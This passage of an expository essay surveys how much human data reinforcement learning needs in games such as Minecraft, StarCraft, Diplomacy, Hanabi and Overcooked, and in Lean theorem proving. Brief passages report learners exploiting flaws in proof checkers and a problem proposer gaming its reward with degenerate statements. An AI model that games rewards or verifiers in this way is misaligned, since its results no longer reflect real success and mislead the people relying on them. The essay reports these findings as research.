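The drawback of shaping is that the learner tries to raise the shaped reward even where it differs from the real aim. Berner and colleagues discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. They believe training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the shaped reward.

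### A strategy game learned from wins and losses

A more recent result separates these kinds of help more clearly. Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game in which players expand across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random play without demonstrations, shaped reward or a league. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was superhuman. It topped the weekly rankings ten times in a row and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

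The agent did need a curriculum. On full-size maps the two bases start at least 17 steps apart, and random players rarely captured one. Training therefore began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart, and the gap widened in stages as the agent improved. Designing this curriculum required knowing that nearby bases are easier to capture, which is far less information than a replay or a table of rewards contains.

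In a test of reward shaping, agents with a shaped reward led those without one by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48. By then, the best agent without shaping had overtaken two of the four with it. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns of play as these test agents. It won 22 games and lost 1 against an earlier program that had used human replays, a shaped reward and a population of opponents. In this game, shaping seems to have sped up training without determining how strong the agent could become.

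But Generals.io is a much easier exploration problem than StarCraft. A player has fewer than 5,000 possible moves each turn, and the researchers' simulator can run over 40 million turns a second on one processor. Their success makes it more plausible that StarCraft could be learned without replays, but it doesn't show how much computing that would take.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a game of mining and building in a randomly generated world. To find a diamond, a player must collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes.

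With a normal mouse and keyboard, even the first log in Minecraft is hard to collect by chance. A player facing a tree must choose to attack 60 times in a row, at 20 choices a second. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a random player has a one-in-two chance of attacking at each choice, so the probability of 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)^60. At that rate, the first such run would take about 3.7 billion years on average.

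The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they do not show which keys the player pressed. Researchers paid people to play while software logged their actions, then trained a network to infer the actions from the video. After training on 1,962 hours of these recordings, the network identified key presses correctly 90.6% of the time. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labeled actions.

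They then used RL, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A randomly initialised policy earned almost nothing, because it too rarely reached even the first rewards. A policy that started from imitation learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron, probably because it was so unlikely to try smelting. With extra imitation of videos about the early game, RL produced an agent that found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The human players found diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%.

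As with AlphaStar, starting from human data was not enough. Without a KL penalty, the agent stopped improving after 100,000 games and made only the first few items. The researchers think that while learning to chop wood, it forgot skills that would have earned rewards later.

DreamerV3 solved a version of the problem without demonstrations. It learns a model that predicts how the game will respond, then practises on those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this without human data or an adaptive curriculum.

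*RL-GPT* (2024) reports a 2% success rate for DreamerV3 on the diamond task, compared with 20% for video pretraining, but the two programs played under different conditions. DreamerV3 chose from a short menu of actions, in which crafting an item was a single choice. Blocks also broke much faster than usual, so it never had to hold down a button for 60 choices in a row, which was the obstacle that made the first log almost impossible to get. It also earned rewards for items along the way. DreamerV3 succeeded without demonstrations, so this easier version of the task doesn't require them, but the mouse-and-keyboard version still might.

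Human play can also be useful when practice is dangerous, since a half-trained robot might injure someone or break something while exploring. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) imitates this limit on real-world practice by giving its agent, Dreamer 4, 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and no access to the game during training. The agent can practise in a model learned from the recordings, but it still relies on people having explored the game first.

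### StarCraft without replays

Attempts to play StarCraft II without replays have used other forms of human knowledge. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that started at random and trained against itself and a few scripted opponents, but its designers had divided the game into separate parts for it to learn.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding language models a description of the game, access to it and an empty file. The models wrote programs, tested them in games and revised them, all without replays. The finished programs then played on their own. The hardest built-in opponent cheats by seeing the whole map and receiving extra resources. None of the programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could beat it, but three programs by OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra played it 16 times each and won 16, 5 and 12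 games.

Practice contributed to the models' success. On a simpler, unpublished game, letting the models play while they wrote their programs raised the success rate by 10 to 78 percentage points. But the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text, probably including StarCraft guides and code for other bots. Their programs also played only built-in opponents, so the results do not show that they could match AlphaStar against people.

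## Games in which the right move depends on other people's habits

In Go and one-on-one StarCraft, a good enough strategy is safe against any opponent. But when players share interests, even partly, the value of a move depends on the others' habits. In such games, self-play can produce an agent that scores perfectly with copies of itself but fails with people.

### Two drivers on one road

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Both score 1 if they keep to the same side, left or right, and 0 if they collide. The game has two stable outcomes, both drivers on the left or both on the right. Each is a Nash equilibrium, and the rules favour neither.

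In self-play the policy is a single number p, the probability of keeping left. Against a copy of itself, the learner's average score is:

p² + (1 − p)²

The score is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes p away from the middle. A run that starts at 0.51 ends at 1, and a run that starts at 0.49 ends at 0. Neither trained driver ever crashes with a copy of itself, but the two crash whenever they meet each other.

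Game theorists call the choice among several stable outcomes equilibrium selection. More computing power cannot help an agent make this choice, because a driver with a perfect score has nothing left to learn. The problem grows quickly with the number of conventions. If a task needs ten independent either-or conventions, two separately trained agents agree on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or about once in a thousand pairings.

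### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without allies. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches the attack, so allies need to expect the same plan. Researchers often use a version called no-press, in which players cannot talk.

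In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play, with no human games and no shaped reward. A player often has more than 10^20 legal actions in a turn, so DORA searched for new actions by making small changes to those it already rated highly. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

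The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be one seventh, or 14.3%.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
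| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other. Weakness alone can't explain DORA's result, because SearchBot should then have done well against six copies of DORA. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed could not play well together, which is the drivers' problem on a much larger scale.

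The agent that started from human games used nearly the same learning method as DORA but scored more than three times as much against SearchBot. It did best when the researchers froze the network that proposed moves and stopped training early. Both steps limited how far it could move away from human play.

### Human-regularised reinforcement learning

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a more direct way to limit that movement. They added a KL penalty to the value that the agent tries to maximise when it searches for a move. AlphaStar had used such a penalty mainly to help exploration, whereas here the purpose is to keep the agent's play compatible with people's. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise:

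Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

Q(a) is the expected score of action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a policy trained to imitate people assigns to a. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, and λ determines how heavily it is penalized.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to π(a) therefore has to be the same for every action:

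Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action, so the agent copies people. When λ is very small, the action with the highest value gets nearly all the probability. If two actions have the same value, the agent chooses between them in the same proportion as people do, for any λ.

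For example, suppose that people who meet on a pavement step to their right 60% of the time, and that they pass safely if both step to their right or both step to their left. Stepping right is then worth 0.6 and stepping left 0.4, so the agent's odds of stepping right are (0.6/0.4) × exp(0.2/λ). It steps right 65% of the time if λ is 1, and 92% of the time if λ is 0.1. A slight human habit is enough to determine which side the agent prefers, and the reward strengthens that preference.

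Self-play complicates this, because the partner is learning too. Suppose λ is 0.1 and both copies have started stepping left. Stepping right is worth 0 and stepping left is worth 1, so the odds of stepping right are 1.5 × exp(−10), or about 1 in 15,000. The copies stay on the left despite the human habit. If λ is 1, the odds are 1.5 × exp(−1), so each copy steps right 36% of the time. Responding to a partner who does that raises the figure to 53%, and with repeated responses it settles at about 68%. A large λ therefore leads back to the human convention whichever side the copies start on, but it also preserves some of people's indecision about which way to step.

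With λ set to 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human moves. Jacob and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, their agent's KL divergence from the human policy can be no larger than the largest possible reward divided by λ.

### Diplodocus against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built the penalty into self-play training. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some with a high λ who play much as people do and some with a low λ who play for the best score. It picks its own moves with a low λ, so it plays strongly while expecting roughly human behaviour from others.

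Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent. Diplodocus-High, trained with larger values of λ, averaged 27% of the score and came first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and came third. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd.

An agent trained only to exploit a model that imitates people averaged 23% and came sixth. The standard error on these averages was about 4 percentage points, which is too large to conclude from the tournament that Diplodocus was better than this agent or the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

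### What human text added in Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, an agent that negotiated in English. Its planner used self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Its messages came from a language model trained first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

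A model that only imitated those messages would write plausible messages unrelated to its plans. The researchers therefore labelled each message in the training data with the moves it implied, and trained the model to write the message given the moves. During play, the planner supplied the moves. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a model given neither the plan nor the board.

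In 40 anonymous online league games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Human text gave it a shared language and examples of what players mean by their messages. Cicero may have needed these to take part, but they may not be why it scored so well. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models on the full game, cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to better strategy.

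### Hanabi and Other-Play

Some researchers have tried to do without human data by training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two strangers trained this way match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both can distinguish from the rest.

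Their method, Other-Play, finds such choices by training the agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

J is the pair's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and each φ swaps things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine equal levers. Always pulling the third lever no longer scores well, because the partner's third lever is a different one in each game.

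Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with separately trained agents. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Training with Other-Play, which relabels the colours, raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.32, or 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

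In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But someone has to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable, and Other-Play can only avoid arbitrary choices. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has no distinct option like the 0.9 lever, so an Other-Play driver can do no better than pick a side at random.

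### Overcooked and populations of artificial partners

Another approach is to practise with partners who have different habits. Researchers usually test this on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a model of a human player, and concluded that training needed human data.

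Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, challenged that conclusion with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some agents may learn to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers saved copies of each agent when it was untrained, half trained and fully trained, then trained a new agent with all these frozen copies as partners. The copies could not adapt, so the new agent had to notice what each one was doing and adjust to it.

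In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup with human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and participants preferred it. Including half-trained and untrained partners in its training more than doubled its deliveries with a stand-in for a human player, from 4.7 to 10.6. However, the researchers built the model of human play from little data. They recorded five games in each of five kitchens and used only half of that data for the model. The study shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a model based on a small sample of human play, but it doesn't show that human data has nothing to add.

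The result is consistent with DORA's failure. A kitchen has few conventions, and a cook's direction is visible almost immediately, so 32 partners can cover most of what a person might do. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

Even a large population of artificial partners can also leave out what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every artificial partner learns to make it. When a person decides to make tomato soup, the trained agent spoils the plan, because none of its partners had a reason to make it.

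Later methods try to create this variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which searches for different conventions. In a user study, it was the only agent that did better with people than an expert human partner did. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They block parts of the game during training so that agents face a wider range of situations, and find that these agents work well with people. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, get their best results by varying the environment as well as the partner. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward agents for influencing their teammates. In a 30-person study,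 this improved the performance of teams of two people and one machine.

### Coding models and written conventions

The largest recent gains came from language models that write game-playing programs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write programs that would cooperate with unknown partners, and gave them two hours to test the programs in self-play. The game was Overcooked V2, a harder version of Overcooked in which some kitchens require partners to form a convention during play. In one of these kitchens, pairs of separately trained agents averaged 23 points with Fictitious Co-Play and −11 with Other-Play, while pairs of programs written separately by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218.

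It is unclear how much these programs depend on human text. Models trained on much the same text may make the same choices for that reason. Chirra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the standard kitchens, yet its programs still beat the older methods, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. They did not try to isolate the effect of shared training text. Their Overcooked tests also paired programs with other programs, not with people.

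The Hanabi experiment measured the value of human conventions more directly. The partner was a bot that follows conventions written by a community of human players. Earlier agents that scored above 24 with copies of themselves scored at most 5.56 with this bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 when the model had no description of the conventions and 20.25 when it could read one. The bot scores 21.05 with itself. Even the programs written without the description probably had some human influence, because the models could recall most of these conventions when asked.

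The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play, with an added incentive to match the moves of a program that followed the written conventions. The network scored up to 21.97 with the bot and played about as well with copies of itself as the best earlier agents did with theirs. A written description was enough to select the convention, and the network learned to play well within it through self-play.

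### Language, manners and law

Language is the clearest case of a convention that agents cannot learn from practice alone. Agents that have to communicate can invent a working code, but Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Diplodocus, point out that the code would almost certainly not be English. Any other set of words would work equally well, so the agents earn no extra reward among themselves for using English.

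The same is true of manners and much of the law. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local custom about who goes first. A simulated society might discover that it needs a minimum age for signing contracts, but it couldn't find out that a particular country has set it at 18. Other laws are less arbitrary. Almost any group does better with a rule against assault, so agents that practised living together might discover one.

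The amount of human data needed depends on how many conventions a task involves and how easily people can write them down. A driver can learn which side of the road to use from one sentence. A language has tens of thousands of words whose use depends on context, and speakers could not list all the rules they follow, so a learner needs many examples. Learners also need new data occasionally, because people keep changing their words and laws.

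## Theorem proving: a reliable checker and a shortage of problems

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so theorem proving has a verifier as mechanical as the rules of Go. But a learner also needs statements to prove that are neither too easy nor too hard, and the rules of mathematics don't supply them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Euclid's proof that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n uses the number n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In Lean, a user can type `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The user must then show that p is prime and larger than n. A typed step like the `let` line is called a tactic, and after every tactic Lean displays the goals that remain.

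Lean uses the tactics to assemble a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. It treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel only has to confirm that the result has the type "Q and P". This check is routine computation, even for a proof that took years to find.

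This makes proof checking an unusually dependable source of reward. A test suite tries only a finite number of inputs, while Euclid's proof covers every n. A human or machine judge can give an essay a high mark because it sounds right, but a Lean proof with a gap gets no reward.

Most of the remaining risk comes from errors in the software. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no forbidden axioms. It also mentions an exploitable flaw that Lean's developers have since fixed. Kripner and Straka (2026) found in *NanoProof* that a common interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof their system found and checked it again as ordinary Lean code. Such precautions matter in RL because a learner that makes millions of attempts may stumble on a flaw, and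 training would then reinforce exploiting it.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers" is therefore false, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. Contradictory assumptions have the opposite effect and make a statement trivially provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) corrected errors of both kinds in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems.

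### Each theorem is a new board

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play reaches all later positions from there. Hubert and colleagues point out that theorem proving has no such universal starting position. Work on a theorem about prime numbers may never lead to a position that is useful for proving one about triangles.

A prover also has no improving opponent to make its tasks harder. With a fixed list of problems, it eventually solves some every time and the rest never, which leaves little for RL to learn from.

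Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that the rules of Go determine what counts as winning, but the rules of mathematics don't determine which statement to work on. A proof checker determines only what counts as a proof. People have traditionally chosen the problems, and they have written few of them in formal languages. One of the largest collections of formal proofs at the time, drawn from five proof assistants, held about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of Python code on GitHub.

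### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind's AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search to Lean. Given the current goals, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. The search tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail and explores the positions that result. Each tactic costs one point of reward, so shorter proofs earn more. The search values a tactic at:

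Q = γ^(n − 1)

Here n is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof, including this one, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that completed the proof would score 1, and the first of 11 tactics would score 0.35.

Some tactics split a goal into parts, as in Euclid's proof, where p must be both prime and larger than n. AlphaProof then counts only the tactics in the longest part, so a split into parts of 3 and 10 tactics counts as 10, and a split into parts of 6 and 7 counts as 7. This favours balanced splits. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part does. Unlike a Go player, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, so it can return to any earlier position.

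The network first learned from human material, predicting public code and mathematical text and then imitating steps from proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. For practice problems, DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of its Gemini language model to translate them into Lean. The model translated each problem many times, producing about 80 million formal statements.

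The translator had learned from about 2,500 problems that experts translated by hand. It then improved by training on its own translations. Where a problem already had a correct translation, a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove the new one equivalent to it, and the translations it proved equivalent became training data. By the end, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems right at the first attempt.

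Mistranslations did little harm to training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, so the false claim about subtraction, for example, gives practice in disproof.

A program called the matchmaker chose which statements to attempt. It prioritized new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, which kept the difficulty near AlphaProof's level without an opponent. The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs the search had found, with a tenth of each batch still coming from Mathlib.

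The RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor). Translating the problems took about 100,000, so supplying the tasks took more computing than learning from them.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof can repeat the process on a smaller scale. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these alongside the original. On 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one TPU and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants raised this to 58.3%, using 500 TPU-days per problem.

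At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

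Both of the problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where it got 33% of problems right, compared with 81% in algebra. Poor practice material may therefore have limited AlphaProof's performance, but people also find combinatorics hard to formalise, and the experts' first attempts to formalise one of the two problems failed.

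| Human input to AlphaProof | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens | Pretraining |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | About 300,000 | Demonstrations |
| Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million | Source of 80 million practice statements |
| Problems translated by experts | About 2,500 | Training the translator |
| Hand-translated practice problems | About 3,500 | Extra practice |
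| Pairs of a problem and a variant | 791 | Examples for writing variants |

Gemini had also learned from human text, and AlphaProof could use the definitions and theorems in Mathlib. AlphaProof needed no human solutions to its 80 million practice statements, but nearly all of those statements began as problems people had written.

### Why imitation of human proofs comes first

AlphaGo Zero was able to start from random play because the rules of Go give the network a list of at most 362 legal moves to choose from. In Lean, however, the network must write each tactic as text. NanoProof, Kripner and Straka's open system modelled on AlphaProof, uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the only right tactic is a particular string of five tokens, a network that picks tokens at random will write it about once in 3 × 10^23 attempts.

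Kripner and Straka say they used supervised training before RL because producing valid and varied tactics is difficult. Their network first learned from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then from 258,000 proof steps in Mathlib. They did not train a version without these stages, so their results do not measure how much each one contributed. Adding more human data between the two stages, in the form of 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, brought no improvement.

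The network's tactics still lacked variety after imitation. In one run, the network proposed duplicate tactics so often that 32% of positions had fewer distinct options than intended. Forcing more variety in the first token raised the share of problems solved by 2 percentage points when the search was short.

During RL, NanoProof practised on 96,967 automatically translated problems. After 45 hours on eight GPUs, its best version solved 50.8% of miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts each. AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two minutes of search, but it used more than 10,000 times as much total compute. A small project can therefore reproduce the general method, but it still needs human proofs and human-written problems.

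### Provers that use less human data

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind built for Olympiad geometry, needed no human problems or proofs for training. A program drew random diagrams, and a deduction engine derived as many facts as it could from each one. Tracing a fact back through the deductions gave a theorem and its proof. Some of these proofs depended on points that did not appear in the theorem. A language model learned from these examples to suggest useful extra points, which the engine could not do.

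People still wrote the engine's deduction rules and the program that drew the diagrams, and both work only for geometry. The original AlphaGeometry solved 53% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years. AlphaGeometry 2, with roughly ten times as much synthetic data and a much faster engine, solved 83%. On the 2024 IMO geometry problem, it added a point E that made angle AEB a right angle and finished the proof in 19 seconds.

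*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal et al., 2019) introduced DeepHOL Zero, a Google prover that learned from human theorems without seeing human proofs. Proofs in HOL Light, the proof assistant it used, often depend on choosing the right few earlier theorems from thousands, which a random prover would rarely do. DeepHOL Zero therefore tried theorems that shared distinctive terms with the goal. It outperformed provers that had learned only from human proofs and came close to one that combined imitation with RL.

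Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, went furthest. It started with a random network and only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and had to invent conjectures and prove them. The software allowed only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, so even the untrained network could write valid conjectures. The proof environment listed the legal steps.

At first, Minimo proved only about 10–20% of its conjectures, but it also learned from its failures. If the prover sets out to prove 2 + 1 = 0 and derives 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, training can treat the attempt as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without this relabelling, Minimo ended up proving only easy conjectures.

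Over five rounds of 200 conjectures, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also proved more theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game as it trained, although neither was part of its training. But its harder conjectures were usually just longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof was:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

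Here e is the identity, and multiplying by e changes nothing, so the conclusion reduces to e = e. Minimo also never added its theorems to its library, so it had to prove everything from the axioms. Such proofs can be exponentially longer than proofs that build on earlier results.

These systems could learn without human proofs partly because they never had to write tactics as free text. DeepHOL Zero chose from a fixed list of tactics, Minimo chose from the legal steps in its environment, and AlphaGeometry used an engine for the deductions. In AlphaProof and NanoProof, the network first learns to write usable steps by imitation.

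### Self-Guided Self-Play

Self-play is meant to supply the missing problems. A proposer writes problems and earns reward when they are difficult but possible for the solver. In long runs, however, proposers tend to find problems that meet this test without teaching the solver anything useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added a third role, a guide that judges the problems.

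The experiment began with 3,323 target problems in Lean, most of them translated automatically from human-written problems. All three roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which already had extensive training in Lean. Each round had three steps.

1. **Propose.** For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer (which the paper calls the conjecturer) writes a simpler, related statement.
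2. **Solve.** The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks them.
3. **Update.** The solver learns from its correct proofs of problems that it solved no more than half the time. The proposer learns from the reward below. The guide does not change.

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, R_solve is 0 when s is 0 or among the highest 30% in the batch, and 1 − s otherwise. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for a statement that the solver proves in only a few of its attempts.

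R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if any assumption is unnecessary. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole guide score to 0, so the statement gets no reward however well its difficulty suits the solver. Suppose a statement has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. Its guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75 and the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. The rewards are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each batch.

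To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of proofs and problems the models have written, R₀ is the initial share solved, and A is the estimated ceiling. C_mid sets where the curve rises, and B sets how steeply. The ceiling for self-guided self-play was 7% higher than for the best method using RL alone. After 6.3 million generations, the small model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could with four attempts at each target.

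RL alone did not solve 1,346 of the targets in 4 million generations. Self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of these, but it took 8 million generations. It also overtook STP, its closest predecessor, after about a million generations. STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma published in 2025, bases new statements on theorems the solver has already proved rather than on those it cannot prove yet.

Without the guide, the proposer's statements got worse. More than 80% eventually had conclusions made of claims joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these statements, so it had more training data, but it solved fewer targets.

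The guide raised the ceiling only modestly, though, from 65.5% to 67.1%. Fits to random halves of the same data varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so the gap is only weak evidence that the guide helped. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. A version with neither the targets nor the guide did no better than RL alone, even though it produced many difficult problems.

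The researchers also tested a fixed proposer, much like the Gemini model that writes AlphaProof's variants. It did better than RL alone but worse than a proposer that learned without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer wrote. The solver's attempts also have to stay varied. With one popular RL method, the solver became almost deterministic and solved most problems either every time or never, which left the proposer almost no reward to learn from.

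Human judgement also shaped the guide. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the generated problems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The guide favoured clean statements partly because of this work, and its ratings of relevance depended partly on what the model had learned from mathematical text.

### What makes a theorem worth proving

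Most true mathematical statements are worthless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) uses a deliberately silly example to show how quickly they multiply. If you join every pair of k true statements with "and", then keep doing the same to the results, the number of statements grows as k, k², k⁴, k⁸ and so on, ignoring small factors. Ten statements become about 10^16 after four rounds, without any new ideas.

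In AlphaProof's matchmaker, "interestingness" means a mixed record of success and failure on a problem. This is a good guide to what a learner should practise next, but a theorem can be difficult for a particular prover without being important. Minimo's conjecture about e, for example, could pass the same test.

Usefulness is a better candidate, and a machine can estimate it without human ratings. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest ranking a theorem by how much it shortens the proofs of others. A result that replaces 50 lines in each of a thousand proofs is clearly valuable. But the ranking depends on which proofs are counted. If they come from Mathlib, the measure favours theorems that help with the mathematics people have already chosen to formalise. If they cover everything provable, they include endless pointless combinations. Self-guided self-play avoids this choice by measuring relevance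 to a fixed list of targets that people supplied.

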